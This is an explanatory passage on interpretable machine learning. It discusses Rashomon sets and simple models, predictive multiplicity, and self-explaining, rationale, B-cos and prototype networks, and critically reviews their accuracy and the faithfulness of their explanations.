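Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that when a black box is more accurate than a transparent model, medicine should often prefer the black box, even if nobody can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without fully understanding its mechanism. The justification for using these drugs is evidence that they help. Medical explanations have a poor record, since treatments that made sense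 in theory have turned out to be useless or harmful in trials. If a hospital gives up one percentage point of accuracy on 10,000 patients so that its staff can follow the model, about 100 more patients get a wrong prediction.

London's argument doesn't apply where the readable model is equally accurate, because a hospital then loses no accuracy by choosing it. The argument is relevant to problems more like the average TabArena dataset.

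The usual reply is that test accuracy can hide errors in the data, and that people have a chance to see those errors in a readable model. Researchers normally test a model on records held back from the same database it learned from, so a fault in the database affects the test as well. For this reason, the misleading asthma pattern in the pneumonia records would have raised a model's test score. In the New York project, errors in the recorded times made some consequences of a power failure seem to come before the failure itself. The team's models made perfect predictions from these consequences, so they would have looked like the best of all if judged on accuracy alone.

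This reply weakens the comparison with aspirin more than it weakens London's principle. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and observe what happens to them. A test on held-back records only checks whether a model can reproduce the past, including doctors' past decisions. An equivalent trial would let the model guide some patients' care and compare their outcomes with those of other patients. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma problem in a black box, but some patients with asthma might have died during it. With the additive model, doctors could find the fault by looking at a graph before sending any patients home on the model's advice.

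A readable model with a subtler fault could still pass such an inspection and need the trial. One good trial also doesn't show that a model will work in every hospital. Wang and colleagues found that their models, readable or not, tended to predict less well outside the state they were trained on, and concluded that each place should train its own model and update it over time. Unlike aspirin, a risk model tested in Florida might therefore need a new trial in Kentucky.

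## Why an accurate simple model often exists

On noisy problems such as predicting rearrests or loan defaults, transparent models are often about as accurate as black boxes. Rudin and her collaborators think this happens because many models fit such data about equally well, and some of those models are likely to be simple. The statistician Leo Breiman called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 Japanese film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

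FICO's loan data are a good example. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model on them, with average accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%. An additive model did best, and a decision tree with only seven endpoints reached about 72%. The models also relied on different columns. This table shows how much the loss of four of them rose when the researchers scrambled one column:

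| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk score | Recent credit inquiries | Revolving balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 1​5% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The logistic regression depended heavily on the revolving balance, but the additive model was just as accurate without using it. A column that matters to one good model therefore isn't always necessary for predicting well.

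### The Rashomon set

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class whose loss is within a chosen margin of the best. If $F$ is the class, $L(f)$ the loss of model $f$, $\hat f$ the best model in the class and $\varepsilon$ the margin, then

$$R(F,\varepsilon) = \{\,f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set. If a class has 1,000 models and 40 of them are within the margin, the ratio is 4%. People have to choose the margin, and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the choice depends on the application.

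One reason to allow a margin is that data often can't separate good models from slightly better ones. If a model is right about 70% of 1,000 test cases, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1000}} \approx 0.014,$$

or 1.4 percentage points. Testing two models on the same people helps somewhat, because only the cases where they disagree affect the comparison. But if they disagree on 100 of the 1,000, the standard error of the difference is still about one point, so a real advantage of one point could easily go unnoticed.

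With 100,000 test cases, the standard error for a single model falls to 0.14 points. Many models that looked equal on the small test would then differ, but some would still be in the Rashomon set because its margin is wide enough to include them.

### From many good models to a simple one

A large Rashomon set may not contain a readable model. Changing a neural network's weights by a millionth gives any number of networks that predict equally well and are equally hard to read. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022, originally titled *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* in 2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr look for conditions under which a large set does contain simple models.

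Semenova and colleagues begin by treating the simple models as a random sample from a larger class. If a share $r$ of the class is good, the chance that at least one of $m$ simple models is good is about $1-(1-r)^m$. When $r$ is 1%, 459 simple models give a 99% chance. They admit that this assumption is artificial, since nobody picks simple models at random.

It also can't explain their own measurements. They estimated the ratio for decision trees seven levels deep on 38 datasets, and even the ratios they call large were only about $10^{-39}$. A random sample would need more than $10^{39}$ simple models to be likely to include a good one, but there are only about $10^{21}$ trees of up to four levels on ten yes-or-no columns. If a dataset has an accurate simple tree, it must be because simple trees are not like a random sample.

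Their more useful theorem assumes that every good complex model $f_2$ has a simple model $f_1$ within a distance $\delta$ of it, and that the loss changes gradually, by at most $K$ times the distance between two models. It follows that

$$L(f_1) \le L(f_2) + K\delta.$$

If $K\delta$ is 0.01, replacing a complex model with its simple neighbour raises the loss by at most 0.01. Each separate neighbourhood that fits inside the Rashomon set contains a simple model, so the theorem guarantees at least as many simple models as there are such neighbourhoods. The guaranteed number grows with the size of the set.

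This argument depends mostly on the assumption about neighbours, that simple models can closely imitate complex ones, which is much of what a sceptic would dispute. Given that assumption, applying the inequality to the best complex model shows that some simple model comes within $K\delta$ of the best loss, even if there are hardly any other good models. The size of the set of good models affects how many simple ones it contains, but the argument doesn't need a large set to show that at least one good simple model exists.

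Rudin and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, but shallow trees can't always do this. If an outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten independent coin flips came up heads, a tree that checks only nine of the flips can do no better than guess, although a neural network could represent the pattern exactly. Few real tabular datasets are likely to be this difficult, but only experiments can show how often simple models come close to the accuracy of complex ones.

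On the 38 datasets, Semenova and colleagues compared logistic regression and single trees with random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Wherever the ratio was large, all five methods performed within about five percentage points of one another, and their accuracy held up on new data. Where the ratio was small, the methods sometimes performed alike and sometimes differed widely. They suggest that if several standard methods perform alike, it is probably worth searching for a readable model. A gap of five points is large for a hospital, though, so similar performance is a reason to search but doesn't show that a readable model will be as accurate.

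### How noise produces more good models

Noise in this context means that the outcome is partly random, given what the records contain. Suppose two models are wrong about 10% and 15% of people, and then a fifth of all outcomes flip at random. A model with error $e$ now has error

$$0.8e + 0.2(1-e),$$

which gives 26% and 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so with a margin of four points the weaker model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

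Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe a longer route that includes the analyst's own choices:

1. Noise makes a model's error vary more from case to case.
2. Models that do well on the training data then tend to do worse on new data.
3. The analyst notices this in validation tests and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good.

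They prove that the variance in step 1 rises when labels flip at random. For step 3, they added noise to four datasets and found that shallower trees did better than deeper ones in validation tests. For step 4, they measured ratios on 19 datasets, and the ratio fell as trees grew deeper or linear models used more terms. Adding a level to a tree creates far more bad trees than good ones.

Step 4 doesn't show that the best simple model matches the best black box, because a class can have a high share of good models by its own standard and still be less accurate overall. That conclusion depends on step 3, where the analyst finds that simpler models predict better. But an analyst could also respond to noise by adjusting the black box. Semenova and colleagues find that boosted models with fewer trees do better in validation tests as noise increases, and a smaller boosted model may still be unreadable.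 With more records, an analyst can also fit a complicated model without mistaking chance patterns for real ones.

Noise can enlarge the Rashomon set even if the analyst changes nothing. When Semenova and colleagues flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average, and the trees' predictions became more diverse on most datasets. They prove only that an upper limit on diversity rises with noise, which doesn't mean diversity itself must rise, and they acknowledge that the evidence for the connection is mostly experimental.

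Their results make it plausible that simple models do well on criminal records and much medical data. They don't justify the paper's stronger conclusion that it is a "false premise" to expect black boxes to be more accurate in high-stakes decisions, since some of those decisions involve large datasets and fairly predictable outcomes.

### Listing every good tree

For small decision trees, a computer search can determine whether a good one exists. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, introduced TreeFARMS, a program that lists every tree whose score is within a chosen margin of the best. Like CORELS, it scores a model by its error plus a penalty for size, which for a tree is its number of endpoints. It first finds the best tree and sets a threshold, for example, 10% above that tree's score. It then searches again and discards an unfinished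 tree only if no way of completing it could meet the threshold. Many of the remaining trees share branches, so the program saves memory by storing each shared branch once.

On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million good trees in 46 seconds. A method that samples trees at random found 488 different ones in the same time. On the COMPAS data, a 15% threshold and a small penalty on tree size gave about a trillion trees. That threshold is loose. If the best total of error and size penalty is 0.35, it admits trees whose total is up to about five percentage points worse.

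Normally, an expert who dislikes something about a model has to turn the objection into a formula and wait for a new search. With the whole list of good trees, software can instead filter the trees that already exist. A court that disliked the CORELS rule list for rating a 19-year-old woman safer than a 22-year-old with the same record could ask for only those trees that rate the 19-year-old as at least as risky. An interactive tool called TimberTrek lets people browse 1,365 good trees for the COMPAS data.

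Rudin and colleagues write that people can easily explore even hundreds of millions of models if someone organizes them well. That seems optimistic unless the experts know what to filter for. Whoever picks from a long list can also choose a tree that suits their own interests and still has good accuracy.

### Is the choice arbitrary for the person judged?

Two models that each classify 70% of people correctly could in principle disagree on up to 60% of them, if they never made the same mistake. A bank may then reject a loan applicant because it happened to choose one model over another equally accurate one. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this problem a "crisis of justifiability" and proposes corrections that give up some accuracy to make models agree more.

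Models can also reach the same decision for different reasons, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls decision-basis multiplicity. Two models might both reject a loan applicant, one because of her debt and the other because of recent credit inquiries. What she would have to change depends on which model the bank uses. The paper compares post-hoc explanations to find such cases, but warns that different explanations don't prove that the models work differently. If both models were short rule lists, she could compare the rules directly.

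*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical models, cites Creel and Hellman's view that an isolated arbitrary decision isn't a moral problem in itself unless some other right requires decisions not to be arbitrary. Its own concern is informed consent, because patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. It also reports that models with greater capacity can be both more accurate and more consistent, which counts somewhat against simple models. But black boxes have Rashomon sets too, and nobody can list all the good models in them, so choosing a black box mostly makes the arbitrariness harder to see.

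Good models can disagree less in practice than in the worst case. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, studied RisCanvi, a risk tool that Catalan prisons have used since 2009. They assembled records of 17,542 releases and searched for point scores of similar accuracy in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise a prisoner's predicted risk. These scores agreed with one another considerably more than the theoretical minimum.

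Where the models still disagree, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each prisoner the lowest risk that any of the models assigns. They prefer this to averaging many models, which is harder to interpret, and to choosing at random, which people tend to dislike. Their policy gives every prisoner the benefit of the doubt, but compared with any one of the models, it can only reduce false alarms and increase the number of missed reoffenders. An outside audit had already found that RisCanvi misses many reoffenders.

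### Rudin's policy proposals

If accurate simple models are common, a government could require organizations to look for them. Rudin goes further and proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, which would put the burden on the companies that sell black boxes. She suggests that selling a black box when an equally accurate transparent model exists could count as false advertising. Companies would find it hard to charge for each use of a public formula, so she proposes paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model. She also warns that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from useful work.

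The ban would need a definition of "equally well", which is difficult, as the Rashomon set shows. If it meant no statistically significant difference, a company with only 1,000 test cases might have to adopt a transparent model that was a percentage point or two less accurate. With a million cases, a black box could escape the ban by being a tenth of a point more accurate. Lawmakers would have to set a margin, and so decide how much accuracy to give up for a readable model.

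A company would also struggle to prove that no suitable model exists. TreeFARMS can show that no small tree built from the given columns meets a threshold on the training data, but an additive model or a tree built from better columns might still meet it. A regulator could therefore probably ask only for evidence of a serious search.

Rudin's weaker proposal, which would require developers to report the accuracy of interpretable methods, avoids some of these problems. Developers would have to try at least one interpretable method, and whoever buys or oversees the model would decide on the trade-off. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to discourage careless attempts. That would work best if outsiders could test their own models on the same data, as they could in FICO's competition.

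Both proposals differ from the European rules described in these papers. Rudin wrote in 2018 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation called for an explanation but not an interpretable model, and left unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate or complete. The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies recidivism assessment as high-risk. According to Singh and Castillo, high-risk systems must, among other things, show appropriate accuracy, robustness and resilience to inconsistencies. Those three requirements apply to the system an organization wants to use, whereas Rudin's proposals would also make it examine the transparent model it could have used instead.

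## Neural networks that produce their own explanations

Rule lists and point scores need input columns that are already meaningful, so they are of little use for photographs or text. Several research groups have instead changed the structure of neural networks so that each prediction comes with an explanation that is part of the calculation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) describes this research as fragmented, with most designs made for one kind of task.

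### A weighted sum with changing weights

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the weighted sum of a linear model but let neural networks compute both the weights and the quantities they multiply:

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,h_i(x).$$

If $x$ is an image, $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in it, and $\theta_i(x)$ is the weight of that concept for this image. The explanation consists of the concepts and their weights.

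Suppose a model for handwritten digits has three concepts, which people have identified as a closed loop, a downward stroke and a flat base. For one image, it calculates the score for "9" like this:

| Concept | Presence $h_i$ | Weight $\theta_i$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Downward stroke | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Flat base | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.9 |

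The model does the same for every other digit and predicts the digit with the highest total. According to the table, the loop is the main reason the model predicts 9.

But the weights come from a network whose input is the whole image. If nothing restricts that network, it could produce the weights 3.22, 0 and 0, which give the same total and credit only the loop. It could also produce 0, 0 and 29, which would attribute the 9 entirely to a flat base that the image barely has. The form alone excludes almost no models, because any black box $F$ has this form if $\theta_1(x) = F(x)/h_1(x)$ and all other weights are zero, as long as $h_1(x)$ is never zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that a model with unconstrained weights is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

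### The stability penalty

Their remedy is to make the weights change slowly, so that the model behaves like an ordinary linear model near each input. During training, they add a penalty for

$$\Bigl\lVert \nabla_x f(x) - \sum_i \theta_i(x)\,\nabla_x h_i(x) \Bigr\rVert.$$

The first term measures how the score responds to small changes in the pixels. The second measures how it would respond if the concepts changed but the weights stayed the same.

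If a smudge reduces the loop's value from 0.9 to 0.8 and the weights stay fixed, the score falls from 2.9 to 2.7. If the loop's weight also jumped to 3.0, the score would rise to 3.5. A weaker loop would then make the model more confident, even though the loop counted in favour of a 9 in the explanation. The penalty discourages such jumps.

The penalty doesn't prevent all of them, because the expression inside the bars equals, up to sign, $\sum_i h_i(x)\nabla_x\theta_i(x)$, whose terms can cancel. If the loop and the stroke were equally present, the loop's weight could fall while the stroke's weight rose at the same rate. The penalty would be zero, but the main reason for the prediction would change.

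Even with perfectly stable weights, each explanation holds only near one input, so anyone who wanted to know how such a network treats digits in general would have to compare many explanations. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) relates these networks to varying-coefficient models, an older family of statistical models whose weights also depend on the input.

### Where the concepts come from

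For structured data, the concepts can simply be the columns. For images, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola train a network to find them. A second network, the decoder, tries to redraw the image from the concept values alone, and the training objective includes a charge for the difference:

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda \times \text{stability penalty} + \xi \times \text{reconstruction loss}.$$

The reconstruction loss keeps the concepts from discarding most of the image, and a sparsity constraint encourages the model to describe each image with only a few concepts. People work out what a concept means by looking at the training images in which it is strongest. This step is itself a post-hoc explanation, because training does not force those images to share one nameable property.

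Concepts that are useful for redrawing an image can also be poor reasons for classifying it. Redrawing a 7 requires knowing its slant and line thickness, which have little to do with whether it is a 7. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a student project's blog post, makes this objection and adds that a single concept may mix several properties.

### How well the explanations hold up

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola report that their model reached 99.1% accuracy on handwritten digits without the stability penalty and 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried. It reached 78.6% on small colour photographs in ten classes, which they consider on par with models of that size. On ProPublica's COMPAS data, it reached 82.0%, against 78.5% for logistic regression. The COMPAS figures are not comparable with the roughly 66% that CORELS achieved for rearrest, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola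 describe the labels as COMPAS risk scores and removed people whose labels conflicted with those of most people with identical records.

They also found that their model's explanations were much more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods. In one example, faint noise changed the predicted probability of a digit by at most 0.0001 but visibly changed the post-hoc explanations. However, for their own model they measured only how much the weights changed relative to the concepts, so large changes in the concepts would make the model look more stable.

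In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) showed that a small change to an image can greatly change a self-explaining model's concepts without changing its prediction. They trained a model with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then searched for small alterations that would keep the predicted digit but move the concepts towards those of another digit. One altered 9 was still classified as a 9, but its concepts resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, altered images were generally closer in their concepts to some image of a different digit than unaltered images were to the nearest image of the same digit.

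Zheng and colleagues had not expected the weights to change so little in these attacks. The model combined the weights for a 9 with the concepts for a 2 and still predicted a 9. This suggests that the network that produces the weights did much of the recognition, and that the concepts mattered less than the explanation implied. The design makes this easy, because Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately put most of the model's capacity into the weights. Zheng and colleagues propose making the concepts stable too, but that would not ensure that people could name them.

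Explanations for ordinary images were disappointing as well. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a blog post about a project in which four graduate students rebuilt the model, reports accuracy similar to the original's on digits and the COMPAS data, but accuracy fell more as the stability penalty increased. The students struggled to find even one example whose explanation made sense. They judged this by eye and tested only one reimplementation, so the evidence is modest. They also built a version that encouraged the concepts to vary independently, which made the concepts somewhat clearer, but they still overlapped.

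### Picking the words first

One way to make the explanation part of a text model's calculation is to limit what the predictor receives. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) splits the model into two networks. A selector reads the whole text and picks words from it, called the rationale. A predictor then makes the prediction from those words alone.

Nobody tells the selector which words to pick. The two networks train together to minimize

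$$\text{squared prediction error} + \lambda_1 \times (\text{words picked}) + \lambda_2 \times (\text{switches}),$$

where a switch is any point at which the text goes from picked to unpicked words or back. In their tests on beer reviews, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. Five adjacent words in the middle of a review then cost $5 + 2 \times 2 = 9$ units of $\lambda_1$, while five scattered words cost $5 + 2 \times 10 = 25$. The model therefore tends to pick phrases.

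Selecting parts of the input is a series of yes-or-no choices, so ordinary gradient training can't adjust it directly. Lei and colleagues sample random selections and make the successful ones more likely. *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) notes that later versions sometimes replace the sampling with a continuous approximation.

The beer reviews averaged 145 words and came with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. For 994 of them, people had marked which sentences were about which aspect. About 96% of the words the model picked for appearance came from the right sentences, as did 95% for smell and 80% for palate. An attention model, which gives every word a weight instead of removing words, scored 81%, 88% and 65%. The ratings were strongly correlated, so the researchers first chose reviews whose ratings differed more. Otherwise, a comment on taste could have helped predict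 the rating for smell, and picking it would have counted as a mistake.

On a technical question forum, the better of the two selectors used about 12% of a question's words. It found similar questions slightly better than a model that used the full body, scoring 54.6 against 53.0 on a ranking measure out of 100.

### When the choice gives away the answer

The predictor receives only the words the selector picks, so its prediction can depend only on those words. But the selector receives the whole review, so it could classify the review itself and encode the answer in its choice of words. For example, it could pick "the" from every negative review and "a" from every positive one, and the predictor would learn the code because the two networks train together. Keeping rationales short doesn't prevent this, because the position of a single word in a 145-word review can carry $\log_2 145 \approx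 7.2$ bits, and a five-level rating needs only about 2.3.

The beer results make such a crude code unlikely, since most of the picked words came from relevant sentences, but they don't rule out a subtler code that also picks relevant words. Suppose a reviewer writes that a beer smells of coffee but also of wet cardboard. The selector could pick only "smells of coffee". The predictor would correctly report a good smell from those words, but the selector would already have weighed the two comments against each other, and the explanation would leave out the cardboard.

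*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that training a selector and predictor together lets the model encode its prediction in which parts of the input it selects. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained to work with any subset of the input. This predictor hasn't learned the encoding, so it should do badly if a selected word such as "the" only signals the prediction. *FR* (2022) describes a related problem, in which the predictor overfits to uninformative words picked by the selector, and proposes giving both networks a shared encoder.

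Even a faithful selection explains only part of the prediction. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that such a model shows which words it uses but not how it uses them, because the predictor is also a complex neural network.

### Turning a network into one linear map

B-cos networks are designed to show how much each part of the input contributed. Böhle and colleagues introduced them for images in 2022. An ordinary unit adds a constant, called a bias, to its weighted sum, but a B-cos unit has none. If $\hat w$ is its list of weights, scaled to length 1, its output is

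$$(\hat w \cdot x) \times |\cos(x, \hat w)|^{B-1}.$$

The cosine measures how well the input's direction matches the weights, from 0 for no match to 1 for a perfect one. If $B = 1$, the second factor is always 1, so two inputs of length 10 with cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give outputs of 9 and 3. If $B = 2$, the outputs are 8.1 and 0.9. A larger $B$ therefore shrinks the output by a larger factor when the match is poor, and training pushes the weights to line up with patterns that matter for the task.

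For any given input, the second factor is just a number, so the unit multiplies its input by a fixed list of weights. The same is true of every other part of the network. Each layer becomes a matrix $W_l(x)$ that depends on the input, and the whole network collapses into one:

$$f(x) = W_L(x) \cdots W_2(x)\,W_1(x)\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

An ordinary network also reduces to something like $W(x)x + b(x)$, but the term $b(x)$ comes from the biases and can't be attributed to any particular input. Without biases, the contributions of all the pixels or words add up exactly to the score.

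The B-cos explanation is the weighted sum of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, with the raw inputs as concepts and no stability penalty. Its weights are the product of the network's own layers, so a separate network can't set them freely, but they still depend on the whole input. In a language model, attention layers calculate how much information to pass to each word from every other word, then mix the information in those proportions. The B-cos explanation treats the proportions as fixed and credits only what is mixed. If "not" affected a prediction only by changing the proportions, it would get no credit, although deleting it could reverse the prediction.

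### B-cos language models

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted three small pretrained language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, into B-cos models. They removed the bias terms, replaced the linear steps with B-cos steps at $B = 1.5$, and trained the models to classify news topics, film reviews and hate speech.

The paper on B-cos language models describes their accuracy as comparable to that of ordinary models, with a loss of about 1% on news and hate speech. Its hate speech results also include averages of 80.8% for ordinary BERT and 78.6% for the B-cos version, a gap of about two points. The loss was larger on film reviews, where BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 89.9%, or about 70% more errors. Twenty extra rounds of general pretraining raised it to 91.8%.

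To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues masked the words an explanation ranked highest and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. A larger fall means the masked words mattered more. The table shows the average fall, in percentage points, for the B-cos model's own explanations and for the best post-hoc method on the same model and on the ordinary model.

| Model and task | B-cos explanation | Best post-hoc, same model | Best post-hoc, ordinary model |
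|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, news | 64.2 | 58.0 | 52.2 |
| BERT, film reviews | 75.3 | 70.1 | 58.3 |
| BERT, hate speech | 59.7 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| RoBERTa, news | 62.5 | 55.3 | 50.0 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 75.2 | 74.7 | 49.2 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech | 51.3 | 51.5 | 46.9 |

Wang and colleagues emphasize the advantage of B-cos explanations over post-hoc explanations of ordinary models, which averages 14.6 points for BERT. But that compares explanations of different models, and a model that relies on fewer words will lose more confidence when those words are removed. When both kinds of explanation are applied to the same model, the advantage is smaller, and for RoBERTa it is nearly zero on two of the three tasks. The post-hoc methods may also have been at a disadvantage, since the one based on Shapley values used only 25 samples. B-cos explanations are still at least nine times faster to produce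 than those of the strong post-hoc methods that Wang and colleagues timed.

Five students in computer science or computational linguistics rated explanations for 50 texts and found the B-cos ones clearer and closer to human reasoning. However, an explanation can resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its prediction.

Pushing a model to rely on a few strong patterns can also make it more biased. In the hate speech data, people had labelled 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" as toxic. The ordinary BERT labelled 53% of these posts toxic, the B-cos version 57%, and a version with $B = 2.5$ 74%. Wang and colleagues expect clearer explanations to make such biases easier to find, but they leave testing this to future work. They tested only classifiers, not models that generate text.

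### What each design guarantees

Suppose a website removes someone's post as hate speech and shows her the model's own explanation. What she can rely on depends on the design:

| Design | What she can be sure of | What she still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Self-explaining network | The concepts' contributions add up to the score | What the concepts mean, and why they got these weights |
| Select-then-predict | The predictor received only the highlighted words | Why the selector picked them, and how the predictor used them |
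| B-cos network | The words' contributions add up to the score | How the other words influenced each word's weight |

She can't tell from any of these guarantees whether the site would accept the post if she rewrote one sentence. The new wording could change the concepts, the selection or the weights, so she would have to run the model again, as she would with a black box.

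## Prototype networks

With a self-explaining network, people must infer what a concept means from the images in which it is strongest. A prototype network reduces this guesswork by tying each learned feature to a patch of a real training photograph. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, ProtoPNet (Prototypical Part Network). A ProtoPNet explanation shows part of the new image beside the training patch it supposedly looks like.

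### From a photograph to a score

Suppose the input is a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, one of the 200 species in a standard bird dataset called CUB-200-2011. ProtoPNet classifies it in four steps:

1. The backbone, an ordinary image network, turns the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each of the 49 cells holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph.
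2. The network compares every cell with every prototype. A prototype is a learned list of the same length, and each species has ten of them, for a total of 2,000.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps only the score of the best-matching cell.
4. The head, a linear layer, multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up to give a total for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

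For the comparison in step 2, the network calculates the squared distance $d$ between the two lists (the sum of the squared differences between their entries) and converts it into a similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d+1}{d+\varepsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the result finite when the two lists are identical. Here is a toy version with two species and two prototypes each, ignoring $\varepsilon$:

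| Prototype | Smallest squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker, head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Woodpecker, wing | 0.04 | 3.26 |
| Cardinal, head | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| Cardinal, wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the woodpecker scores 7.19 and the cardinal 3.50. A softmax converts these scores into a probability of about 98% for the woodpecker.

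This works like a point score, except that the network computes the items itself.

An explanation that shows only the strongest matches can mislead. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) demonstrates this with two kinds of penguin. In the toy model, suppose another photograph scores 3.9 and 0.3 on the woodpecker prototypes and 2.5 and 2.4 on the cardinal prototypes. The model classifies it as a cardinal, by 4.9 to 4.2, even though the strongest single match is to a woodpecker's head.

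### How training ties prototypes to photographs

Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages. In the first, they adjust the backbone and the prototypes together to minimize

$$\text{classification loss} + \lambda_1 \times d_{\text{own}} - \lambda_2 \times d_{\text{other}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{own}}$ is the smallest squared distance between any cell of an image and any prototype of its own species, and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the same for prototypes of all other species, both averaged over the training images. The second term pulls at least one cell of each image towards a prototype of the right species, and the third pushes all its cells away from prototypes of other species. The head's weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for the rest.

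The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from any training image of the same species. Each prototype is then exactly the backbone's output at one place in a real photograph, which the software can show people.

Projection changes the model, so it could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction survives if the prototypes move only slightly and the right species leads by enough. With ten prototypes per species, their theorem requires a lead of at least $20 \log 2 \approx 13.9$ points, so it covers only very clear cases.

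The third stage adjusts the head's weights, with a penalty that drives most of the −0.5 values towards zero. Without the penalty, many explanations would include reasons like "it doesn't look like a cardinal" for classifying a bird as a woodpecker.

### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same backbones and the same training images, cropped to the bird:

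| Backbone | With prototypes | Without |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes improved accuracy with the two weakest backbones and reduced it by 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points with the others. For someone free to choose the backbone, the relevant comparison is between the best results, 80.2% with prototypes and 82.3% without.

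Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box. But each species then has 30 prototypes, and combining ordinary networks usually raises their accuracy too, so this result doesn't show that prototypes avoid a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The woodpecker's head matched its prototype because the backbone produced similar lists of numbers for the two image patches. A viewer who sees the patches side by side will assume that they matched because of something visible, such as a red crown. That assumption may be wrong, because nobody has worked out what the numbers encode.

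Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested the assumption in both directions. First, they looked for patches that the network matches but a person would not. They took correctly classified bird photographs and searched for noise, too faint for people to notice, that would move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head came to match the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, and the network still predicted the right species.

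They tested this on the five strongest prototypes for each of 200 images and counted an image as a success if at least one match moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of images with a ResNet-18 backbone and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training the networks on deliberately perturbed images lowered these rates to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell by about 20 points, to 56.3% and 58.8%.

Noise like this has to be designed for the purpose, and it causes errors in ordinary networks too, so the experiment provides little evidence about everyday photographs. It does show that a small distance doesn't guarantee any visible resemblance.

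The second experiment is closer to what could happen in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues applied heavy JPEG compression, which people can barely see, to the training images of 100 of the 200 species. The networks classified 80% to 82% of test images correctly when the images of those species were compressed in the same way, but only 45% to 50% when no test images were. The similarity scores of the top prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression, although the photographs looked the same to a person.

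The networks had evidently learned to use compression to identify species. Their explanations still showed heads and wings, so a viewer could not have discovered this from them. A hospital that scanned most of its cancer patients on one machine could have the same problem. When the researchers compressed a random half of the training images, across all species, accuracy on the two kinds of test image differed by less than two points, but someone has to suspect the compression before they can apply this remedy.

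### Rectangles in the wrong place

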